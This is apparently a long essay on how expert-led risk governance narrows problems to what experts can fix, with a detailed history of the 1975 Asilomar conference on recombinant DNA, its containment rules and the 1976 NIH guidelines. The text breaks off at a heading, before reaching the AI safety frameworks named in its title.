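# How expert-led risk governance narrows problems to what experts can fix: from recombinant DNA to AI safety frameworks

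## What it means to say that experts narrow a risk

Expert-led risk governance means letting the people who understand a technology best decide which of its dangers need controlling, and how. Scientists may call a moratorium (an agreed pause) on some of their own experiments, an academy may convene a meeting and publish guidelines, or companies may write rules for their own products. When the rules come mainly from the people who develop the technology, this is usually called self-regulation. The best-known precedent dates from 1975, when molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Scientists in later fields have often used that meeting as a model, and AI companies now publish their own policies on the severe risks of their systems.

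The case for expert-led governance is that specialists usually notice a new hazard first and know which precautions would work, while legislatures are slow. Critics can accept this and still object that the approach leaves out other questions people might ask about a new technology, such as who profits from it, who could misuse it, and whether anyone needs it.

### The charge

*CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut, 2015), an essay on gene editing, presents the objection as a sequence. Experts first narrow the question to the risks they know best, which already requires everyone else to defer to their view of what is at stake. A public debate may follow, but only within the limits of what the experts consider proper to discuss. If somebody still raises a larger question, the experts conclude that this person has not understood the science. In this way, the essay argues, science comes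 to "shape the forms of governance that societies are allowed to consider".

The important word is "allowed". Critics claim that when experts leave a topic out of a meeting, which is ordinary in itself, the omission later binds people who never attended. By the time a parliament takes up the technology, they argue, the only question still open is whether it is safe by the experts' definition.

Paul Berg, one of the organisers of the 1975 meeting, later credited it with letting geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and her co-authors read him as taking for granted that researchers have a right to proceed, and that only a technically defined danger could justify holding them back.

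Hurlbut (2025) adds in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has bred distrust in the end. This claim about consequences is separate from the claim about democracy. Even if the public kept trusting experts who had quietly taken a decision away from it, the objection to their taking it would still stand.

### Four ways of not knowing

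Why would experts' questions shrink in one particular direction? Andy Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, offers an answer in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012). A conventional risk assessment needs a list of possible outcomes, a magnitude for each, and a probability for each. The assessor multiplies every magnitude by its probability and adds up the results:

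expected harm = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + …

The sum works only if people have good grounds for both the probabilities and the list of outcomes. Stirling treats confidence in each separately, which gives four conditions. The grid below shows one hazard for each condition.

| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods well established** | Risk: a crash on an ordinary airline flight | Ambiguity: farmers giving up local seed for patented genetically modified (GM) seed |
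| **Likelihoods not established** | Uncertainty: a new engineered organism escaping and crowding out a native species | Ignorance: refrigerant gases damaging the ozone layer, before anyone suspected it |

Airlines have a long record of flights and everyone agrees on what a crash is, so calculating the risk is informative. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, accepts this for airline safety and for the epidemiology of familiar diseases. Anyone can describe what might go wrong with an engineered organism, but there is no record of past releases from which to estimate how often it happens. For this reason, Stirling (2014), in *Towards Innovation Democracy*, classifies novel living organisms and nanotechnologies under uncertainty.

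The seed example is different because people will disagree about whether an outcome is a harm even when it is certain or has already happened. One person looks for toxicity and finds none, while another sees that farmers now depend on a single supplier. In the refrigerant example, nobody had given ozone damage even a low probability, because nobody had listed it as a possible harm.

Bayesian statisticians object to the uncertainty cell because they treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a careful person can always supply. Stirling replies that people can produce numbers, but under uncertainty equally competent people produce different ones, and nothing makes one set official. The best evidence for this comes from comparisons of energy technologies, where quantitative methods are mature. Stirling compiled 63 studies of the technologies' health and environmental costs. Many reported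 tiny uncertainty ranges or none at all, so a minister who read only one of these would have seen a clear answer. Yet the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

Ambiguity resists calculation more stubbornly still. Suppose a ministry compares GM seed, conventionally bred seed and seed that farmers breed themselves, using three standards:

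- on yield, GM comes first, conventional second and farmer-bred third;
- on rural livelihoods, farmer-bred comes first, GM second and conventional third;
- on ecological effects, conventional comes first, farmer-bred second and GM third.

GM then beats conventional on two standards out of three, conventional beats farmer-bred on two out of three, and farmer-bred beats GM on two out of three, so counting standards produces no overall winner. Stirling appeals to work in rational choice theory, in particular Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of modest conditions together. Experts can still help with such questions, but the theorem means that somebody has to decide how much livelihoods count against yield, and expertise in toxicology gives no special authority to make that decision.

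Stirling calls the resulting failure "closing down", which happens when an appraisal gives decision-makers a single prescription as though the evidence allowed no other. An appraisal opens up the choice when it sets out several defensible courses and the assumptions behind each. Jasanoff and her co-authors accuse experts of treating every hazard as if it belonged in the same part of the grid as the airline crash. Experts then either give the other hazards numbers that the evidence can't support or leave them out.

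### Publics who dispute the question

The part of the charge about dissent draws on older work by Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, revisits the nuclear power disputes of the 1970s. The official definition of risk covered human deaths from the radiation that plants release in routine operation. By that measure nuclear power was safer than driving or cycling, and its opponents looked irrational. But an opponent could accept every official figure and still object, because the definition excluded illness short of death, damage to the environment, uranium mining, waste that stays dangerous for very long periods, the link between plutonium and weapons, and threats to civil liberties. It also covered only a single plant, when many people wanted to know how many more would follow.

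According to Wynne, officials and scientists kept attributing the opposition to something the public lacked. Critics named this the "deficit model", and by 2000 a House of Lords committee had openly abandoned it. Wynne counts five versions in circulation since about 1990. In these, the public supposedly lacks scientific knowledge, trust, an understanding that science cannot offer certainty, an appreciation that "real" science bears no responsibility for its applications, or knowledge of the benefits.

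Wynne acknowledges public ignorance of the science. In European surveys in the 1990s, more than 30 per cent of people seemed to believe that only GM tomatoes contain genes. But Wynne argues that such ignorance is universal, even among scientists, so it alone cannot explain why people oppose some technologies and welcome others. When fieldwork used open-ended questions, people raised a different worry, about effects that nobody has predicted. They wanted institutions to admit the limits of prediction, have an accountable plan for surprises, and allow debate about the purposes of the innovation. They typically did not want the work stopped.

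That kind of fieldwork is good at showing what bothers people but much weaker at showing how many it bothers. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress* (Smallman, 2017) provides broader support. It compares 18 reports of British public dialogues from 2002 to 2011, on subjects from stem cells to GM crops, with expert reports and government responses on the same subjects, using software that groups words by how often they occur together. The public reports were broadly in favour of new science, but they described risks and ethical problems as unpredictable and as part of the technology itself. The experts thought more research would make the same problems manageable, and the government shared their view. The public reports are write-ups, not transcripts, so some of the contrast may come from the people who drafted them.

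Interviews also provide direct evidence that scientists use deficit explanations. In *Safe and Sound*, a study based on interviews about emerging biotechnologies, scientists attributed the public's critical view mainly to lack of knowledge and to particular groups that monopolise attention. *Genetically modified foods and human health* (2026) still traces concern about GM food partly to deficits of social trust and poor risk communication.

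The experts do have a good case on the narrow question of safety. *Rationalizing the GMO Debate* cites long-term research that found no validated evidence that GM crops harm health or the environment more than crops bred by other methods. So the scientists can be right about safety while many of their opponents are arguing about something else. Some opponents do make claims about safety, however, and some of those claims are false. Correcting them does not shut down debate, and the charge that experts narrow a risk would go too far if it treated every correction that way.

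### Whose business the rest is

Experts who keep to the hazards they can measure need some account of where the other questions belong. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn describes how scientists provide one through "boundary-work", which means attributing selected characteristics to science to distinguish it from other activities. They do this to extend their authority, to exclude rivals, or to protect their autonomy by making others responsible for the consequences of their work.

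Gieryn's example of protecting autonomy is a 1982 report from a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. Officials in the Reagan administration worried that open scientific communication was helping the Soviet military. The panel distinguished basic research in universities from its technological application, attributed most of the leakage to equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, and concluded that university research should stay unrestricted. But the panel blurred this distinction when it discussed the value of science, where funding was at issue, by stressing how much American technology owed to basic research.

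Jasanoff and her co-authors describe the same pattern in biomedicine, where researchers acknowledge that access to treatment is unfair but tend to dismiss this as "someone else's business". Gieryn, who is more careful than some who borrow the idea of boundary-work, notes that the panel's two positions need not contradict each other and leaves it to the public and legislators to debate whether its advice served national security. Finding boundary-work therefore doesn't settle much, since some questions really are someone else's business.

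### Narrowing and scoping

Defenders of the experts can reply that nobody can decide anything without limiting the agenda. If biologists met for a few days and tried to settle laboratory safety, patents, weapons and farm incomes, they would settle none of them, and they have no special standing on most of these subjects. Critics also seem to fault scientists both for taking over more of the public's business when they pronounce on justice and for excluding justice when they decline to.

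Stirling answers part of this. After an appraisal that opens up a choice, "decisions will still be made", but in a more openly political way. Stirling's example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' contrasting recommendations with their reasons and still sets an interest rate. The committee shows that a body can air its disagreements and act, but its own agenda is very limited, so it doesn't show that a body can do without a limited agenda. The government sets the committee's inflation target, and ministers who answer to Parliament decide on taxes and spending, so few people would accuse the committee of suppressing the question of how to fund hospitals.

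The committee's position is a fair example of scoping, which means openly limiting a meeting or document to part of a problem while someone else has the power and duty to handle the rest. Narrowing means limiting a question to the hazards experts can measure and control, in a way that then limits what others can decide. Both differ from framing, which means choosing what a problem is about. No one can avoid that choice, and it comes before anyone assesses a risk.

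Experts need not set the limits of a risk assessment alone. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018), in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, go through an idealised assessment stage by stage and argue that outside groups can help define its boundaries at the start, including which alternatives it compares. They concede that lay people have much less to contribute once the probability calculations begin. It would therefore be odd to call an assessment narrow merely because specialists did the calculations.

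Some cases fall between scoping and narrowing. A body may state its limits honestly but refer the remaining questions to an agency that has no power to act on them, or to nobody in particular. This falls short of scoping, and it becomes narrowing once later decision-makers treat the short list they inherit as complete. Whether a body has narrowed a question does not depend on its motives. Wynne describes the habits involved as inadvertent, and entirely public-spirited scientists could narrow a question as effectively as self-interested ones.

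### Four checks

Four checks help tell narrowing from scoping in a particular case: who took part, what the agenda left out, whether control became the condition for going ahead, and where the omitted questions went.

The charge of narrowing is stronger if most of the people who set the agenda stood to gain from permission to proceed, and weaker if people with no stake in the technology helped choose the questions. Attendance alone is weak evidence. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) observe that schemes to widen participation in science have often struggled to make it more responsive or just. Stirling (2008), in *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"*, warns that a participatory exercise can be framed to support a decision as easily as an expert analysis can.

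It would be unfair to blame a meeting for leaving out something that nobody could have known. Omissions from the agenda support the charge that experts narrowed the risk only if someone was already raising those topics at the time and the experts present had no method for handling any of them. Claims that nobody knew also need checking, since Stirling notes that dissenting voices gave early warnings about ozone depletion. The charge is weaker if the missing topics were minor or were left out for reasons unrelated to what experts can measure.

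The check on control examines what was required to get permission. If it was enough to show that the hazard could be controlled, and nobody had to argue that the work was worth doing or compare it with other ways of meeting the same need, then "can this be done safely?" has replaced "should this be done?", as Jasanoff and her co-authors allege. A process in which refusal remained a real option would be evidence against the charge. In 2011, for example, Germany's national Ethics Council reported on testing embryos for genetic disease before implantation. Eleven members advised against permitting it under any circumstances, while a majority of thirteen would allow it only under tight restrictions, and the German parliament followed the majority.

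What happened to the omitted questions matters most, because it can overturn the other findings. A closed meeting of specialists with a short agenda is still scoping if a body with authority took up the remaining questions in time to change the outcome. If no such body existed, or if it acted only after money, patents and infrastructure had made one path hard to leave, the charge that the experts narrowed the risk is stronger. A promise to return to the questions is more credible if there is a procedure for doing so. The US National Research Council proposed one in 1996, in which officials would keep revisiting the original choice of risks and questions as they gained experience.

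The hardest case to judge is one in which citizens use lawsuits, boycotts or protest to reopen a question that scientists had excluded, without being invited to do so. Jasanoff and her co-authors read the long conflict over GM crops this way. That supports their view that the exclusion was a mistake. It also counts against the strongest form of their claim, since people who reopen a question have evidently not lost the power to consider it. How much power they lost depends on what could still be changed by then.

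## 1971–1975: Asilomar and the containment of recombinant DNA

The safety rules that biologists agreed at Asilomar in 1975 grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University had planned four years earlier. Berg, a biochemist, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and can make cultured human cells look like tumour cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into *Escherichia coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June one of the course's teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the virus's genes might make a common gut bacterium dangerous.

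Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work in the autumn. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major American funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981, and was therefore responsible for the resulting rules. Berg and Pollack helped arrange a first meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, where about 100 scientists reviewed the known tumour viruses and found no evidence that any had caused a human cancer. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

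Mertz had been thinking about more than infection. She had taken a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with the biologist Ethan Signer, who discussed how people might use gene manipulation for therapy, eugenics and war (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). She told the class at Cold Spring Harbor that the Stanford group was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering". So the same people were discussing the wider questions from the start, but Berg stopped because the bacterium might make someone ill, and scientists went on to pursue that question.

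### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1972 the technique became much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points, and Mertz found that it leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon used it to combine two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. When Boyer described this work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, two scientists there asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, in about half an hour, those who had not yet gone home voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences.

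Singer and Soll (1973), who had chaired the conference, warned in their draft of the letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary. The draft did not address who would use the technique or for what.

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six other scientists at MIT for a day in April 1974. Their conclusions came out that July, over eleven signatures, as a letter to the journal *Science*. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

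- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strains did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked only that colleagues "carefully weigh" experiments with ordinary animal DNA, and they admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory observed this moratorium, although many scientists disliked it. Cohen had threatened to write a rival letter when he learned that the April meeting had included no plasmid specialist, but he signed this one after Berg invited him to.

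Before the Asilomar meeting, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* had largely settled who would take part and what would end the pause in research. It called for an international meeting of "involved scientists", meaning people who did the work, and for a pause until someone had evaluated the hazards better or until "adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". Under the second condition, scientists could resume work without knowing how dangerous the organisms were, provided they could contain them.

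### Who came to Asilomar

Berg collected suggestions for guests but decided the final invitation list himself. According to Fredrickson, it came to about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), the law professor Roger Dworkin, who spoke at the meeting, counts 82 American and 52 foreign scientists, not including the organisers, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. One of the four was Daniel Singer, vice president of a bioethics institute and husband of the organiser Maxine Singer. Green, another of the lawyers, remembers five nonscientists, all of them lawyers, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*. He also recalls that a young molecular biologist asked "What are you doing here?" on learning, on the way to dinner, that he was talking to a law professor.

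A few guests worked for companies, including General Electric, the Merck Institute and the drug maker G. D. Searle. The participant list Fredrickson prints includes nobody from a trade union or an environmental organisation, although laboratory staff would have been the first exposed to an accident.

The organisers had also left gaps in the expertise they needed for their own question, because they chose guests who did the experiments, and those people were not necessarily experts on the hazard. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris thought the meeting lacked ecologists "with a global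 point of view". The organisers partly conceded the point in their report, noting that the biologists who build these molecules do not usually study how bacteria survive in nature and would need help from people who do.

The best-known critics stayed away. On the Wednesday, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. Nine bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists from the Boston area had signed it, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, and Signer, who had taught Mertz. They did not believe the molecular biology community "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take part. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

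Berg had invited Beckwith, so the organisers were not wholly to blame for the critics' absence. Dworkin thinks the critics were right, by their own standards, to refuse. A few dissenters could not have stopped the statement, and their presence would have given it authority.

Berg pointed to the journalists at Asilomar as proof of openness. His retrospective for the Nobel Prize website, *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), notes that they made up more than a tenth of the participants and were free to criticise everything once the conference ended. They had agreed to publish nothing until then, so the public could learn how the scientists had decided, but could not comment before they decided.

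The evidence on who took part supports the critics fairly well. Nearly everyone with a say wanted to do this kind of research, and one man chose them. But their interests differed. Virologists, plasmid researchers and researchers who studied phages (viruses that infect bacteria) each suspected that outsiders would restrict their field and spare others, so all of them had reason to examine one another's claims of safety.

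### How weakened bacteria broke the deadlock

The meeting ran from Monday 24 February to noon on Thursday 27 February 1975. David Baltimore of MIT opened it by telling the participants that they would consider both benefits and risks, but that the risks mattered more. He added that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Three working groups had prepared proposals, and the first went badly on Tuesday morning. Richard Novick's group on plasmids and phages wanted to sort a long list of experiments into classes, each with its own restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that the group's recommendations would harden into legislation. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now demanded that it end without such restrictions, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Very little had changed, and there were still almost no data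 on whether the new organisms were dangerous. The experiments that might provide the data were the ones under suspicion.

That afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on what became known as biological containment. Until then the discussion had mostly been about physical containment, which uses measures such as sealed cabinets and filtered air to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Brenner wanted researchers to use organisms that would die if they got out. The idea applies to both the host, the bacterium that receives the foreign DNA, and the vector, the plasmid or virus that carries it in.

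A rough formula shows why this helped people who could not agree about the danger:

chance of harm = chance of escape × chance of surviving outside × chance that a survivor does harm

Suppose an optimist puts the last factor at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at one in ten. They will never agree on the chance of harm. But if somebody breeds a bacterium that is ten thousand times less likely to survive outside, both of them must divide their estimates by ten thousand, and neither has to persuade the other first. (These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody at Asilomar had good ones.)

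The effect was quick. A group of phage specialists worked late on Tuesday and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning. The working group on animal viruses also changed its mind. Its original report had proposed that most experiments go ahead under existing guidelines for tumour viruses of moderate risk. One member, Andrew Lewis, had refused to sign it and had written a minority report asking scientists to wait for safer vectors. A day later the group issued a unanimous version that endorsed biological as well as physical containment. The final rules for animal viruses were close to what Lewis had asked for.

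The formula also shows that weakening a bacterium reduces only the harms that depend on its escaping by accident and surviving. This precaution does not address deliberate releases or who owns the technique.

### What the Summary Statement required

The organisers set out the rules in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which *Science* published in June 1975. The statement begins with two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of experimental design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement then describes four levels of containment.

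| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that, on the available information, should not be noticeably more harmful or harder to treat | Also no pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
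| Moderate | A real chance of producing an agent that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Also gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards; weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | Possible effects severe enough to endanger staff or the public | Also airlocks; changes of clothing and showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

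Some experiments fell outside all four levels. The organisers said that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of any culture in which the recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.

A researcher who wanted to clone monkey DNA in *E. coli* would use an enzyme to cut the DNA into random fragments, then join each fragment to a plasmid. Each bacterium that took up a plasmid would grow into a colony carrying one fragment. At this stage no one would know what the fragments did. Berg and colleagues reasoned that the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect humans. The researcher therefore needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector with a demonstrably limited ability to grow outside it.

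The colonies had to stay under moderate containment until the researcher had fully characterised the fragments. After that, a purified gene with a known, harmless function could go into an ordinary vector in a low-risk laboratory. If a fragment turned out to contain a toxin gene, the work had to stop. Work with frog DNA needed only low-risk containment from the beginning, with the safest host and vector available.

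These rules made cloning monkey DNA harder to start than it had been under the moratorium. Before, a biologist had only to think carefully before going ahead, but the new rules required a weakened host and vector, which other laboratories were still building in February 1975.

The organisers acknowledged that they did not know the odds. They called the first estimates of risk "difficult and intuitive", gave their own ignorance as the reason for caution, and asked for regular reassessment, with stricter protection at the beginning. In the terms of Stirling's grid, they treated the problem as uncertainty and did not invent probabilities to make it look like the airline crash, so this is not an example of the false precision that critics accuse experts of. But they did limit the list of outcomes, which ran from infection and toxins to cancer and ecological disruption and left out anything people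 might do with the technique deliberately.

### The lawyers' evening and the vote

Dworkin describes three days of slides and technical questions. When someone raised a point of public policy, the chair ignored it or ruled it out of order, because the programme had set aside Wednesday night for policy. The only policy opinion people kept repeating was that they must avoid outside control.

On Wednesday night three lawyers had twenty minutes each to speak. Singer told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would have to have a say in it. Alexander Capron, of the University of Pennsylvania, accused them of avoiding the policy questions they had come to settle and said government would insist on a role. Then Dworkin explained that they might be liable if their work injured anyone, and that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. These points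 were elementary to a lawyer, but Dworkin writes that the scientists found them "novel, shocking, and frightening".

Several of the people drafting the conference statement told Dworkin the next day that the session had strongly affected it. The lawyers had argued that the public deserved a part in the decision, but the scientists seem to have acted on their other message, that outsiders would intervene if scientists did not regulate themselves strictly enough. Dworkin had advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep outsiders away. Capron, as Michigan Public (2025) reports, likewise remembers the lawyers warning that others would step in who would not be "as well informed or as solicitous". Fredrickson concludes that the evening made the scientists close ranks. They thus treated the lawyers' case for public involvement as a reason to finish the decision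 quickly and make it strict.

The organisers worked through most of the night, and the participants, who had to leave by noon, received their draft at 8.30 on Thursday morning. Berg hoped to avoid ballots, but Brenner forced an early one on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority raised their hands. The participants then discussed the document point by point. People read out amendments too fast for anyone to write them down, and when they asked for more time, the chair reminded them of the deadline. Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting.

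As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on accepting the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Witnesses counted four or five votes against, including those of Cohen, Lederberg and Watson. Anderson told Fredrickson years later that he had voted yes because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and so could not reject the statement completely.

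The haste probably did little to narrow the agenda, because the opponents at the table did not want a wider one. Lederberg and Watson had argued against restrictions all week, and a slower vote might well have produced looser rules about the same hazards. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the provisional statement, which had no legal force of its own, as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

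### What the agenda left out

The programme did not cover four large subjects: weapons, changes to human genes, commerce, and the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. The experts at the meeting had no method for dealing with any of them, since no level of laboratory containment would have settled them. Whether anyone was already raising these subjects needs to be checked separately for each one.

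Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, records that many people in the 1950s and 1960s feared deliberate misuse of gene splicing. The fear was fading by the early 1970s, as the United States and the Soviet Union made progress on agreements to ban biological weapons. The organisers could reasonably have thought that diplomats were dealing with the problem. *Spineless again*, a piece by the campaign group Biosafety Now, cites two historians who are more critical. Matthew Cobb holds that weapons were deliberately taken off the agenda. Susan Wright argues that Berg and the other organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary safety controls. The 1974 letter had already asked the NIH for guidelines, which fits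 Wright's view but doesn't prove that the organisers excluded those uses for that reason.

The public argument about human genes was several years old. Beckwith and James Shapiro isolated a gene in 1969 and used the occasion to warn the public about genetic manipulation of people. Berg knew the debate firsthand. In 1970 he had dinner at the Singers' house with Leon Kass, who was about to publish a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology, and he and Kass later wrote to each other about their conversation.

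Stanford already had a commercial interest in recombinant DNA before the meeting. Peter Lobban, a graduate student in Berg's department, had proposed in 1969 that bacteria with recombinant genes could manufacture human hormones. In November 1974, three months before the meeting, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique. Yi writes that Berg already knew about these efforts. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) goes further and describes a Stanford organiser who kept silent because news of the patent would have made the conference look like a way to end the moratorium for profit. Berg had not invented the patented process, and Yi records that Stanford's biochemists objected to the patent so strongly that the university had to justify it. Even so, the other participants did not know, when judging whether colleagues should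 resume work, that some of those colleagues might soon have a financial stake in the decision.

The agenda covered accidental escape into the environment, which was the central worry, but not deliberate release, for example of engineered crops. The organisers, Berg and colleagues, did warn that "serious problems may arise" in the longer term from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. They added that it would be particularly important to learn how the organisms survive and spread before anyone attempted such uses. To their credit, they did not regard their own list as complete. But the knowledge they said was missing was about infection and survival, so they were extending the same safety question to larger volumes. They also didn't say who would have to stop a company from going ahead before the research was done.

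### The organisers' reasons

Berg and Singer told the critics twenty years later that the choice of agenda was "due neither to oversight nor unawareness". They wrote that the organisers had chosen it deliberately, partly because there was too little time at Asilomar and partly because the applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". Berg added in 2004 that the participants had expected people to take up the remaining subjects once they were "imminent and estimable".

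The argument that the meeting had no time for wider questions is strong, though limited. The scientists barely managed to agree on laboratory precautions, and they never properly took in the evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause disease. Adding a session on eugenics and patents would probably have left them with no rules at all. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), an excerpt from a piece by one of the nonscientists at the 1975 meeting, reports a consensus at a reunion in 2000 that Asilomar had succeeded only because the organisers deliberately confined it to safety.

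Lack of time explains why the meeting did not discuss misuse or ownership, but not why the organisers made no provision for anyone else to do so. Their 1974 letter asked the NIH for a safety committee, and it could also have asked another body to look at those subjects. That summer, the French government responded to the letter by forming two committees, one for safety limits and one for the ethical problems of the research. Whatever the ethics committee achieved, its existence shows that safety could be handled separately without dropping the ethical questions.

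The claim that applications were remote holds up best for changing human genes and worst for commerce. Mertz, who had worried about genetic engineering more than most, went ahead with the SV40 project partly because she believed that putting DNA into a bacterium was still a long way from changing people's genes. But Berg and Singer themselves write, in the same article, that scientists at the time of Asilomar optimistically predicted important products soon, and that these took longer than expected. The organisers could not have relied on that delay in February 1975, because they only learned of it afterwards, and one of them knew that a university had already applied for a patent.

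Berg's two conditions also cause trouble when taken together. If people wait until a use is imminent, companies and laboratories may already have committed themselves to it. Dworkin makes this complaint about Asilomar, which was held as early as any such meeting could be but, in Dworkin's view, still came after the basic choice had been made. Requiring a question to be estimable before anyone takes it up would postpone some questions indefinitely. For example, no experiment will reveal how much control a patent holder ought to have over a basic technique, because people disagree about what would count as a good result.

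Berg did not think that scientists should answer every such question. In the same retrospective, he doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could resolve disputes over embryo research or engineered crops, and suggests that compromise on these issues may be possible only through politics, by majority rule. This is close to scoping, in which experts handle safety and legislatures handle the rest. In 1975, however, the organisers had not left the rest to a legislature, and Baltimore had told the participants that there was no one else to turn to.

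### Control as the condition for going ahead

Dworkin writes that the idea of not doing recombinant DNA research at all "never surfaced at Asilomar". Participants argued about which laboratory and which bacterium to use, and how many litres. The organisers had also asked speakers to play down the benefits. This sensibly guarded against salesmanship, but it also meant that nobody had to show that an experiment was worth its risk, or that there was no safer way to learn the same thing. The scientists could reply that funding agencies already judged the value of research, but at the NIH the judges were mostly other scientists in the same fields.

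The moratorium is the best evidence against this view. Scientists in fierce competition paused experiments for seven months because of a hazard that no one had demonstrated, and no law required them to. They also left the meeting with a list of forbidden experiments. Yet the organisers ruled out even these experiments only "at this time", with the hosts, vectors and containment then available, which implies that better containment could make them acceptable.

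Only Science for the People proposed to the meeting prolonging the pause for reasons other than containment. The proposal's signers wanted the pause to last until the public could take part, however good the containment was.

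## 1975–2000: What became of the questions Asilomar left out

Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held his first hearings on the new genetics two months after Asilomar. Kennedy gave the scientists credit for thinking about the consequences of their work but called the result inadequate, because scientists alone had declared and ended the moratorium. He complained that they were making public policy in private.

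Kennedy's objection was about who had made the decision. But Congress also had the power to take up the subjects the scientists had left off their programme: weapons, changes to human genes, commerce, and the deliberate release of altered organisms. If Congress or another body with authority had done so in time, Asilomar's short agenda would count as a way of limiting the scope of one meeting.

### Rules for people with federal grants

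The NIH committee that had adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules spent the next year writing fuller ones. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article for the magazine of Science for the People, Park and Thacher (1977) complain that most of the committee's members already used recombinant DNA or planned to. One member, Sidney Udenfriend, directed a drug company's research institute and warned that if non-scientists could question work on DNA, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things".

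The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they assigned each kind of experiment a physical and a biological level of containment. The physical levels, P1 to P4, largely followed Asilomar's four levels, which ran from minimal to high. The biological levels ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to verify the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The NIH had therefore quantified the chance of survival, but still not the harm a surviving bacterium might do.

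The guidelines covered only government-funded research, so a drug company could legally ignore them. They also lacked a clear procedure for revision. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of a procedure was a bigger problem than the guidelines' strictness, because any proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them.

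### Harvard plans a laboratory

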